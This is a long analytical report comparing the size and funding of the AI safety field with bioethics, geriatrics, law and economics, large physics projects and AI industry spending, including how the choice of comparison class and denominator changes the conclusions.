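| Bioethics in the 1970s | 1 (first institutes a few years old) | ½ (sets limits on medicine) | 1 (foundations prominent) | ½ (scholarship and policy, no engineering) | 1 (medicine) | 4 |
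| Aviation safety | 0 (about a century old) | 1 (prevents crashes) | ½ (companies and governments) | ½ (research, rules and inspection) | 1 (aircraft makers and airlines) | 3 |
| Climate work, counted as green jobs | 0 (decades old) | 1 (limits damage from others' activity) | 0 (customers and taxpayers) | 0 (mostly neither) | 1 (fossil fuels) | 2 |
| ITER | 1 (established in 2007) | 0 (builds a reactor) | 0 (governments) | ½ (research only) | 0 (none) | 1½ |
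| Neglected-disease research | 0 (over a century old) | 0 (fights natural diseases) | ½ (governments and one dominant foundation) | ½ (research only) | 0 (too weak a market) | 1 |

These scores are judgements, and adding them up treats every criterion as equally important. The aim and commercial counterpart criteria also overlap, because a field that restrains an activity usually faces an industry that profits from that activity. Without those two columns, bioethics still comes first with 2½, but ITER moves up to second with 1½, and aviation safety drops to 1.

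The weights should depend on the question. If the question is whether AI safety has grown quickly, age and who pays should matter most, which favours bioethics. The commercial counterpart should matter most in judging whether AI companies employ enough safety staff, which favours aviation.

The fields most like AI safety do not have the best data. Neglected-disease research has the G-FINDER survey and green jobs have official statistics, but they score 1 and 2 as matches. A writer who starts with the easiest numbers to find will therefore tend to compare AI safety with fields that hardly resemble it.

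### How the choice goes wrong

A writer who sees the numbers first can usually find a reference class that gives the desired answer. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a forum post, makes this point about predictions in general. An advocate can cite 690,900 green jobs to argue that the AI safety field is small. A critic can cite the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars three years after it opened, and note that AI safety has 50 times as many people. Each comparison sounds reasonable in a single sentence, but the advocate is comparing research with jobs that include waste collection, and the critic is comparing a whole field with one institute.

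The best protection against cherry-picking is to write down the criteria and the list of fields before looking up any sizes, and to publish every result. Scoring fields against the criteria is not enough on its own, because anyone who dislikes the ranking can add another criterion.

Comparing only with fields that succeeded is a less obvious mistake. Flyvbjerg retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result. Anyone who had studied only finished curricula would have learned how long they took, but not how often teams gave up.

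McAleese's list has this weakness. Apollo reached the Moon, the genome project produced its sequence, the vaccine worked, and CERN found the particle it built its largest collider to find. Only ITER is unfinished. The list shows that a few thousand people can be enough, but not how often that many are enough. A fuller list would include the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion machine mentioned in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026). Its backers cancelled it after costs rose far above the early estimates. Flyvbjerg's class of road projects has a milder version of the same flaw, because it contains only completed projects.

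Comparing a young field with a mature one also misleads. CERN opened in 1954, and its 2,500 staff reflect seven decades of stable public funding. It is fairer to measure the older field when it was as old as AI safety is now, but this requires old records and a decision about when AI safety began. AI safety is 25 years old if counted from 2000, but only three if counted from the opening of its median organisation. A writer should try both ages, because a field's third year and its twenty-fifth may have little in common.

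### The objection that AI safety has no peer

These comparisons assume that comparable fields exist, and there are reasons to doubt it. Many AI safety staff work for the companies whose products they examine, one couple supplies most of the philanthropic money, and the worst disaster the field hopes to prevent has never happened. No field in the table has all three features. If no field is comparable, the comparisons make a judgement about AI look more precise than it is.

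People who run projects often claim that theirs is unique and hard to compare with others. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed with this about their own project. For the 59 projects that scored seven or more out of ten, they searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found a precedent for every one, in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a ten to the installation of a warehouse system because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the system in nearly 1,000 other places.

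That is good evidence that people overrate how unusual their work is, but weaker evidence about AI safety, because founding a research field lacks the thousands of precedents that a routine activity like installing business software has. Two of the remedies Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe still apply.

An imperfect comparison class can still serve as a limit. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had done on that scale. The official assumed that the risk of overruns would be higher for nuclear plants than for roads, bridges and railways, so used Flyvbjerg's data on those projects as a floor and planned to adjust the estimate as the work went on. This method requires a reason to believe that the true figure lies on one side of the comparison. For AI safety there is often no such reason, because nobody can say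 whether it should need more or fewer people than ITER.

The other approach is to break the work into parts and find a comparison class for each. This suits field building especially well. A fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors resembles fellowships in medicine or public policy, even if the fellows' subject has no precedent. A team that tests AI models can be compared with engineers who test aircraft, and a policy group with other think tanks.

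Fusion planners face the same problem. Nobody has run a commercial fusion power plant, so planners of STEP, the UK's prototype, draw their reference class from a mix of nuclear fission, large scientific facilities such as ITER and CERN, space missions and major transport projects. Woodruff and colleagues accept that patterns of risk may not carry over from one sector to another, but call mixing sectors the only pragmatic way to make an evidence-based correction.

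The equivalent for AI safety is to report several classes and the spread between them. The table below does this for the counts of people that can be checked, assuming the core of AI safety is 1,000 FTEs.

| Compared with | People | AI safety's core as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| ITER's own staff, 2025 | 1,092 | 92% |
| CERN's own staff | about 2,500 | 40% |
| ITER's staff, associates and site workers, 2021 report | about 3,600 | 28% |
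| CERN's staff and visiting scientists, 2017 | about 17,500 | 6% |
| NASA and its contractors at their peak | about 433,000 | 0.2% |
| UK green jobs, 2024 | 652,100 | 0.15% |

The percentages differ by a factor of about 600. Some rows are headcounts, which make AI safety look smaller than FTE counts would. An average of the six would be meaningless because the rows measure different things, but the spread shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of comparison class. Most of the spread comes from whether the other count includes people who build, install or visit.

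Comparing counts with matching boundaries narrows the range. The core of AI safety is between 40% and 92% as large as the staffs of ITER and CERN. The wide count of AI safety, 1,400 to a few thousand people, should be compared with the wide counts of 3,600 and 17,500. Mismatched counts make AI safety look larger than ITER if its wide count is compared with ITER's 1,092 staff, or tiny if its core count is compared with CERN's 17,500.

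## What building other fields cost

ITER and CERN show how many people a large project employs, but not what it costs to create a new field. The best source on that is Muehlhauser's 2017 study of cases where donors deliberately tried to enlarge a young field. Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), favoured cases that had good written histories and resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. Three of these cases have usable sums: bioethics, law and economics, and American geriatrics.

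### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers took up these questions, and donors paid for institutions where they could work on them full time.

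Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the first major bioethics institute, the Hastings Center, in 1969. The Rockefeller Foundation, two individual donors and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, funded it. The Kennedy Foundation gave Georgetown University $1.35 million to set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, and also paid for ethics programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Callahan later recalled, in a memoir that Muehlhauser quotes, that Hastings had expected to have at most five staff and a budget below $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s it had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million.

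Muehlhauser estimates that building bioethics cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, but does not break the figure down. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of the field, knew of no data on how its funding had changed over time. If the Hastings Center's annual budget rose linearly from zero in 1969 to $1 million in 1979, the center spent about $5 million over the decade. The Kennedy Institute, the university programmes and the federal grants could easily have cost another $5 million. The range is therefore plausible if Muehlhauser meant dollars not adjusted for inflation, which the study does not specify.

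None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Staff at the Kennedy Institute wrote the textbook that many of the new courses used. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster, from 4% of the larger hospitals in a 1983 survey to 60% of hospitals in 1985, after a presidential commission published a model law for setting them up.

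Muehlhauser says the funders of American bioethics "got lucky", and the historian Robert Baker explains why. From 1903 to the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone, so when courts and officials needed an authority on medical ethics, the profession had none to offer. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained marginal. The contrast doesn't settle how much the money mattered, because the United States had both the donors and the unmet need for an authority. But it suggests that the same $10 million to $20 million would have achieved less in Britain or the Netherlands.

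According to Callahan, none of the big national foundations that had supported Hastings made regular bioethics grants after the 1980s. By then medical schools were teaching the subject themselves, so donors paid much less to start the field than it has cost since.

### Law and economics

Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. It had some help from the Volker Fund, a foundation that paid to bring one of the field's founders there. Muehlhauser's account relies mainly on Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008).

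Much of the early growth came from one organiser, Henry Manne, who raised money for courses of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and for similar courses for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Manne also ran a fellowship that sent economics students to law school, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts.

In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding law and economics programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and Olin programmes opened at eight more between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989. Olin led the funding for more than a decade afterwards, so this figure understates the cost of building the field.

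The field was also unusually easy to enter. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of Chicago's law school, remembered getting articles accepted four days after having the idea, and winning tenure by pointing out that, in bankruptcy law too, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A donor will get more results per dollar by funding scholars in a subject with that much left to discover than in a crowded one.

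The wider conservative legal movement had a harder time. Its donors put millions into public-interest law firms organised by region, which became close to local businessmen who tended to drop their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost the whole effort. He urged donors to organise by issue, base most of the work near Washington, depend less on business and compete in the universities.

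By the 1990s, many foundations had shifted their funding to the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s, and to a second generation of law firms that brought important cases to the Supreme Court. Teles judged that none of the first generation came close to that record. This is better evidence than most that strategy can matter as much as the amount spent, because both generations had the same cause and many of the same donors. But it isn't a clean test, since the federal courts had become more conservative by the time the newer firms brought their cases.

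These donors rarely measured results. They knew the people they funded, trusted their own judgement, and accepted goals that might take decades. Teles thinks this worked better than precise measures would have, at least for a goal as diffuse as changing the climate of opinion. If that is right, cost per conversion is a poor guide to the value of some of the best grants.

### American geriatrics

Geriatrics has the best records of the three. The John A. Hartford Foundation began work on the health of older people in 1983 with a four-year budget of $7 million. By April 2015 it had made 577 grants worth $473.7 million, according to Isaacs/Jellinek's *Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact of The John A. Hartford Foundation* (2019). Isaacs/Jellinek, a consultancy that advises foundations, traced 71% of the money to training, about 18% to testing new ways of delivering care, and 5% to policy.

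The foundation changed its strategy several times as it learned what it could achieve with its money. It started by retraining 29 mid-career doctors at four leading medical schools, at a cost of $2.5 million. That was far too few, so from 1988 it paid for "centers of excellence" at medical schools, which would train the people who would train geriatricians. By the early 1990s it was clear that there would never be enough geriatricians, so the foundation began teaching surgeons and other specialists about older patients. It added nurses in the mid-1990s and social workers from 1998.

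In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016), the foundation's former chair describes how this worked. About six programme staff ran the work at first, and partner organisations handled the daily coordination. Nursing centers got renewable grants of three to five years. Trustees sometimes joined site visits because deans and university presidents were then more likely to attend. The foundation also persuaded licensing bodies to include questions about older patients in their exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Unlike the conservative donors, it reviewed every grant except seed grants after a year, and sent an outside evaluator a year or two later.

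The centers of excellence cost $71.5 million and supported 1,164 fellows and junior faculty, or about $61,000 each. The figure is low partly because it leaves out whatever the medical schools and the federal government paid. Isaacs/Jellinek concludes that the centers met roughly half the national need for academic geriatricians, but this compares everyone supported by 2015 with an estimate of the need in 1990. The conclusion also assumes that none of the 1,164 would have entered the field without the centers.

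The results for practising geriatricians were less encouraging. In a 1977 survey, 0.2% of American doctors listed geriatrics as an emphasis of their practice, equivalent to 715 people. The country had 6,789 board-certified geriatricians in 1992 and 11,184 in 1996. Some of this rise must have come from doctors who already treated older patients, because nobody could be certified until 1988. The number then fell to 8,734 in 2010 and to fewer than 7,300 by the time of the evaluation. The American Geriatrics Society considered 20,000 necessary. Geriatricians earn less than colleagues with shorter training, and Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, pays poorly for the slow, team-based care they provide.

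Whether the programme succeeded therefore depends on the measure. It succeeded judging by academic posts, but judging by the number of practising specialists, most of the 1990s gains seem to have disappeared. The results look better again when measured by what other professionals learn. Since 2000, about 24,000 general surgeons have taken a certification exam that includes geriatrics, and Hartford's whole programme for surgeons and related specialists was to cost only $14.8 million over 27 years.

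In the mid-1990s, 23% of nursing schools had a required course in geriatrics. Less than a decade later, 92% of nursing degree programmes had "integrated" geriatrics into at least one course. The change was surely large, but the two percentages do not measure it, because a required course is not the same as some material within another course.

The John A. Hartford Foundation has published different totals for its grants. *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging* puts them at $451 million for 1982 to 2012, and the web page *Dedicated to Improving the Care of Older Adults* gives more than $724 million since 1982. The larger total includes grants made after 2015, when the foundation had turned from training academics towards changing how doctors and hospitals provide care.

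None of these totals covers the whole field. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Geriatric Medicine on the Map* names the Atlantic Philanthropies, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Donald W. Reynolds Foundation as allies in the work. Reynolds launched an $80 million programme for medical schools in 2001. Muehlhauser thinks the Veterans Administration may have done more for American geriatrics than any foundation.

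### Two fields that stayed small

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is the idea that tiny machines could build almost anything by placing atoms one by one. Eric Drexler popularised it in 1986. Philanthropists sustained both fields for decades, but neither attracted much scientific attention. Muehlhauser gives no total cost for either field.

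These fields shared some habits that may have held them back. Their advocates sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighbouring disciplines, their most natural recruits. Those scientists resented the attention and pushed back. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, biologists who study low temperatures changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only firm that sold suitable storage vessels.

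The simpler explanation is that most scientists doubted the central claims, and their doubts about feasibility might account for all of the slow growth. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether the quarrels made any difference. The case matters for a cost comparison because it shows that a field can receive money for decades and remain tiny.

Nanotechnology also shows that one label can cover very different research. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that gave $3.7 billion to research at the molecular scale. None of it was earmarked for Drexler's machines, and most went to new materials made by fairly conventional chemistry. The field that Drexler's supporters had paid to build got almost nothing, so counting the $3.7 billion would wrongly make nanotechnology look like one of the great successes of field building.

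### Converting the sums to 2026 dollars

A dollar in 1974 bought several times what it buys now. The standard correction uses a price index, here the US consumer price index (CPI):

amount in 2026 dollars = amount at the time × CPI in 2026 ÷ CPI at the time

The index averaged about 115 from 1985 to 1989, and 330 is a reasonable round figure for 2026. For law and economics this gives:

$4.45 million × 330 ÷ 115 ≈ $12.8 million, or about $2.6 million a year

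Muehlhauser's own conversion, to 2017 prices, was a little over $9 million, which fits.

The multiplier is about 6.7 for money spent in 1974, 1.9 for 2000 and 1.6 for 2007. Each year's grants would ideally have their own multiplier, but Muehlhauser gives only a total for bioethics, so the table below treats all of that money as if donors had spent it in 1974. It treats Hartford's money as if the foundation had spent it all in 2000, because the foundation's giving started small and peaked in 2007. Salaries of skilled staff have risen faster than consumer prices since the 1970s, so the older sums would pay for somewhat fewer people today than the table implies.

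| Field and source of money | Total at the time | Years | Per year, 2026 dollars | People or posts | Years since the field began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics, all early funders | $10 million to $20 million | about 1969–1979 | $6 million to $12 million | 35 staff and scholars at the two main institutes | 0 to 10 |
| Law and economics, Olin and other conservative foundations | at least $4.45 million | 1985–1989 | at least $2.6 million | Programmes at eight more law schools | about 40 |
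| Geriatrics, Hartford only | $474 million | 1983–2015 | $28 million | about 3,300 people funded | 5 to 37 |
| Cryonics | no total | since the 1960s | unknown | no count | about 60 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | no total | since the mid-1980s | unknown | no count | about 40 |
| Climate mitigation, all philanthropy | $9 billion to $15 billion | 2023 | $10 billion to $16 billion | no count | several decades |
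| AI safety, all philanthropy | about $500 million | 2025 | about $500 million | core of about 1,000 FTEs, not all paid by donors | 3 or 25 |
| AI safety, field building only | $150 million to $215 million | 2025 | $150 million to $215 million | the same core | 3 or 25 |

The starting dates are debatable. The table dates geriatrics from 1978, when it became a recognised medical specialty, although doctors practised it long before. The two ages for AI safety are measured from the founding of its median organisation and of its oldest. The 3,300 people in the Hartford row are former grantees whom the foundation later invited to work together on changing practice, so they include leaders of health systems as well as academics.

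Coefficient Giving's estimate of climate mitigation philanthropy in 2023 covers campaigning, policy work and research as well as field building. It shows what donors will give to a mature cause that many of them care about, so it should be compared with all AI safety philanthropy, not just the field-building part.

Nuclear security is closer to AI safety in its aim, which is to prevent a technology from causing a catastrophe. The Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, tracks donations to nuclear security, but governments pay for most of the work. Under the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, for instance, the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Counting only philanthropy would therefore make nuclear security look much smaller than it is, as it does for AI safety in China. Comparing donations to the two fields shows only what private donors choose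 to support.

### AI safety at the same age

The bioethics total includes funding for scholars' own research as well as for training and conferences, so the fair comparison is with all AI safety philanthropy. In 2025, donors committed about 40 to 80 times as much to AI safety as bioethics received from donors in an average year of its first decade. If Muehlhauser's range was already in 2017 dollars, the figure would be 200 to 400 times as much.

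The gap in people is smaller. AI safety's core has about 30 times as many people as the two main bioethics institutes had combined, and the true ratio is lower because bioethicists also worked elsewhere. Bioethics also spent a lot per person. The Hastings budget was about $67,000 per staff member at the end of the 1970s, or roughly $300,000 in 2026 dollars, although it also paid for workshops and a journal.

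Hartford's grants are a better comparison for AI safety field building because most of them paid for training. The planned budget for the first four years of grants comes to about $5.5 million a year in 2026 dollars. AI safety field building received 27 to 39 times that annual amount in 2025, the third year after the field's median organisation opened.

The gap is much smaller if AI safety is counted from 2000, which makes it 25 years old in 2025. Hartford's programme reached its 25th year in 2007, when the foundation awarded $47.7 million in new grants, or about $76 million in 2026 dollars. AI safety field building received two to three times that. If geriatrics is instead counted from when it became a specialty, its 25th year was 2003. Hartford awarded only $14 million that year, or about $25 million in 2026 dollars, because the stock market had shrunk its endowment. AI safety field building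 received six to nine times as much.

The multiples for AI safety and geriatrics therefore range from two to nearly 40. Hartford's average over the whole period, $28 million a year, is a safer basis for comparison than any single year, and AI safety field building received five to eight times that amount in 2025. Including the other funders of geriatrics would narrow the gap, but donors are clearly spending more each year on building AI safety than any one of these funders spent on the field it built.

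The cumulative totals are closer. Hartford's training grants over 32 years total about $640 million in 2026 dollars, which AI safety donors would match in three or four years at the 2025 rate. It is harder to compare what the money bought. Hartford spent about $200,000 in 2026 dollars on training grants for each person it funded, while AI safety field building cost between $550,000 and $1.1 million for each person added to the core. But the Hartford figure counts everyone who got money and the AI safety figure counts only the field's net growth, which biases the comparison in Hartford's favor.

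### How much the money explains

These cases are weaker evidence than they look in the table. Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and warned that the quicker case studies were even more likely to contain mistakes. The choice of cases also favours fields with good written histories, and historians write more about fields that succeeded. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are the only clear failures Muehlhauser describes in detail.

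The sponsors also had an interest in the subject, since Open Philanthropy was already making grants on AI risk and wanted lessons for them. Its *History of Philanthropy* (2022) lists the other studies it commissioned, most of which concern policy victories or the founding of particular organisations. One, by the historian Paul Rubinson, covers philanthropy's part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The list leans towards successes, as McAleese's list of projects did.

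Hartford paid for the evaluation of its own grants. Its trustees asked for a candid one, and Isaacs/Jellinek criticises the limited spread of many Hartford-funded models of care. But when the consultants asked former grantees and awardees to rate the foundation's impact, only 163 of 1,731 replied. Their average rating was 9.2 out of 10, and those with good experiences were probably more likely to answer. The evaluation also led to an article in *Health Affairs* (John A. Hartford Foundation, 2019). The two consultants wrote it with Terry Fulmer, the foundation's president, who had earlier run programmes on Hartford grants.

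The hardest problem is separating the effect of money from the effect of circumstances. American environmentalism grew at least as fast as any field in the table, and big donors seem to have played a smaller part. Between 1965 and 1970 the share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to pollution rose from 17% to 53%. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations had 40 in 1975. Foundations gave seed money to most of the new organisations but had little to do with the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day. If public concern about AI rose in the same way, AI safety could grow quickly whatever its donors did, and a later historian might wrongly credit the donors.

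Few of these programmes have had a proper comparison group. The Beeson awards are an exception. They gave researchers on ageing up to $150,000 a year for three years, and Hartford contributed $39 million to them. A 2011 evaluation compared 36 medical schools that had Beeson scholars with 34 similar schools that had none. It also compared the scholars with matched holders of another federal research award, and found that the scholars were more likely to study problems such as falls and dementia and to stay at the institution where they had trained. This is reasonable evidence that the awards kept people in the field, although the selection committee may have chosen the researchers most committed to it.

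## Choosing the denominator

AI safety looks well funded next to early bioethics or geriatrics, but that comparison leaves out the size of the industry the field is meant to make safe. Dividing the field's funding by a figure for the industry gives a different impression, and the result depends heavily on which figure is used.

### One sum divided five ways

Philanthropists committed about $500 million to AI safety in 2025. The table divides that sum by five others.

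| Denominator | Amount | AI safety philanthropy as a share | Dollars in the denominator for each safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for climate change mitigation, 2023 | $9 billion to $15 billion | 3.3% to 5.6% | 18 to 30 |
| Research by the leading AI companies, 2025 | roughly $50 billion | 1% | 100 |
| All AI research, 2025 | roughly $100 billion | 0.5% | 200 |
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2025 | about $410 billion | 0.12% | 820 |
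| World GDP, 2025 | about $117 trillion | 0.0004% | 234,000 |

The second and third amounts are rough, because AI companies don't publish a joint total for research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fourfold growth each year implies about $7 billion for 2025. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic spent the same share on research, its research computing would have cost about $5 billion in 2025. To allow for salaries and some rivals' larger budgets, the table uses an assumed $10 billion for each of five leading developers.

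Universities, carmakers, banks and armies pay for AI research too. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* puts annual investment in AI capabilities at more than $100 billion, and the table uses $100 billion as a round figure for all AI research. If the true total is twice as large, the share falls to 0.25%.

For data centres, Bengio and colleagues mention hundreds of billions of dollars in announced investment. Because an announcement is a kind of pledge, the table instead uses what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta actually spent on capital projects, as reported by the technology site Tom's Hardware.

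The share changes by a factor of roughly 10,000 between the first row and the last, although the numerator is $500 million in every row. Field building received 30% to 43% of that money, so its shares are smaller.

Each row also makes a different comparison. The climate row compares what donors give to address two large threats, and on that measure AI safety is doing fairly well for such a young field. The two research rows compare the effort that goes into making AI safer with the effort that goes into building it. World GDP measures what humanity could afford, and almost any research field is tiny beside it. Neglected-disease research received $4.17 billion in 2023, about 0.004% of world GDP. That is nine times AI safety's share, and this ratio is more informative than either percentage alone.

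### Why chips and buildings are a poor match

Data-centre investment gives the most striking of the three AI ratios, but it has little in common with what safety donors pay for. A grant typically covers a few years of salaries. Chips last several years and buildings last decades, so accountants spread their cost over that time. If the average life is five years, the $410 billion investment comes to $82 billion a year.

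Much of that equipment does no research at leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference, which means running finished models. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. These companies also use part of their computing power to serve customers. Taking half as the companies' share, and 73% of that as research, gives:

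$82 billion × 50% × 73% ≈ $30 billion a year

AI safety philanthropy is 1.7% of $30 billion, about 14 times the share in the table. The $30 billion estimate is crude because the $410 billion it starts from includes things like Amazon's warehouses, other companies buy chips too, and chips from earlier years are still running. But it is much closer to the $50 billion for company research than to the $410 billion.

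Even a perfect estimate of research equipment would be hard to compare with salaries, because the two kinds of work use people and chips in different proportions. Studying a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The comparison may improve with time, since Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could hold a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years.

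### Where the 10,000-to-1 ratio comes from

Advocates often repeat that the world spends $10,000 on making AI more capable for every dollar it spends on making AI safe. Longterm Wiki credits this ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Its supporting link goes to a Center for AI Safety page about Russell, and the wiki doesn't show how Russell arrived at the figure. It does give two sums that produce the ratio. Companies spend more than $100 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and philanthropists spend about $10 million a year on safety research:

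$100 billion ÷ $10 million = 10,000

The $10 million figure is the weak part of the ratio. The same page elsewhere gives total safety funding as $150 million to $400 million a year, which would make the ratio between 250 and 670 to 1. It also puts safety funding at 0.0004% of world GDP, or more than $400 million. Its figure for Coefficient Giving in 2024 is also about $10 million, but Coefficient committed $168 million that year.

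A total of $10 million would have been about right in 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the field's spending at $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Russell may have meant a narrower kind of safety research. Applied to the whole field, though, the ratio compares the industry's recent spending with a safety figure that is years out of date.

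Estimates of the numerator are often low in this debate. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post, puts worldwide AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, less than Coefficient's commitments alone.

A $100 billion denominator is 200 times a $500 million numerator. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range from 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1, and notes that the ratio depends on how you count. Even 200 to 1 exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

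### Safety's share of computing power

The share of a company's budget spent on safety is better evidence of its priorities than the ratio of philanthropic to industry spending, which compares two groups of funders rather than two uses of the same budget.

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Within the research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

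Anthropic's definition of safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The denominator was research computing, excluding the chips that answer customers' requests. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. It also left out the computing power for safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests and answers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

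One week is a small sample because training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The safety share would drop during a big training run even if the safety teams did the same work. A full-year figure would smooth this out.

The two percentages also limit how much of the research computing could have gone to AI-led work, assuming that work is part of the total. If half did, its 12% safety share would account for the whole 6%, so AI-led research can't have used much more than half. If it used a fifth, the safety share of the rest was 4.5%. The rest probably includes the large training runs, which would explain its lower share.

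Six per cent of this budget is a great deal of money. If 73% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 went on research, and July's share held throughout, then safety computing cost about $440 million in three months:

$10 billion × 73% × 6% ≈ $440 million

That is a rate of $1.75 billion a year, close to the $1.8 billion that philanthropists are expected to commit to the whole field in 2026. It is also about five to nine times the estimated cost of the safety teams at four companies, excluding computing power. Including computing power therefore changes the spending totals by more than any plausible error in the headcounts.

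Computing power also captures work that staff counts miss. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. If 12% of them were working on safety, there were 3,600 safety agents, or about 30 for every human. An agent isn't a full-time equivalent, and nobody has a good way to convert between the two. But a staff count leaves agents out entirely, and the error will grow as companies hand more research over to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes the aim of building an automated researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment.

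Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines the two inputs. Researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas, and computing power tests them:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, and doubling computing alone raises it by 37%. Under this formula, giving safety 3% of a company's research labour and 6% of its research computing is equivalent to giving it 4% of both. The exponents describe software progress in general, and safety research may depend less on computing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise, which is one reason Anthropic considers computing an imperfect measure.

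Published papers are a poor substitute for either input because companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, as a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out. Counting their papers therefore overstates safety's share of their work.

### Promised shares and actual ones

In the best-known proposal for a safety share, Yoshua Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the five leading companies' $50 billion would be about $17 billion a year, 33 times what philanthropists committed to AI safety in 2025.

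Comparing this third with Anthropic's 6% exaggerates the shortfall, because the proposal covers both ethics and safety and applies to whole budgets, while the 6% is safety's share of computing power. In Silva's data, including ethics nearly doubled safety's share of conference papers. If it did the same for Anthropic's computing, the share would be about 12%, still well short of a third.

OpenAI's promise sounded nearly as large. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power "secured to date" over four years. The last three words matter, because they fix the amount at 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023 while its total keeps growing. Suppose the amount secured by then equalled one year's use, and that use tripled every year afterwards, the rate at which Josh You finds OpenAI's spending on computing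 has grown. Over four years OpenAI would use:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times the original amount

Twenty per cent of the original amount is 0.5% of that total. The share would be higher if "secured" included large contracts for later delivery, but still far below 20% of what the company went on to use.

OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller version of the promise. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never come close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

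The two agencies that paid for the US part of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, made a smaller commitment and kept it. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy set aside 3% to 5% of their yearly genome budgets for ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers could use genetic tests against their customers. The US project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars over 13 years, so the set-aside came to about $6 million to $10 million a year, or $15 million to $25 million in 2026 dollars.

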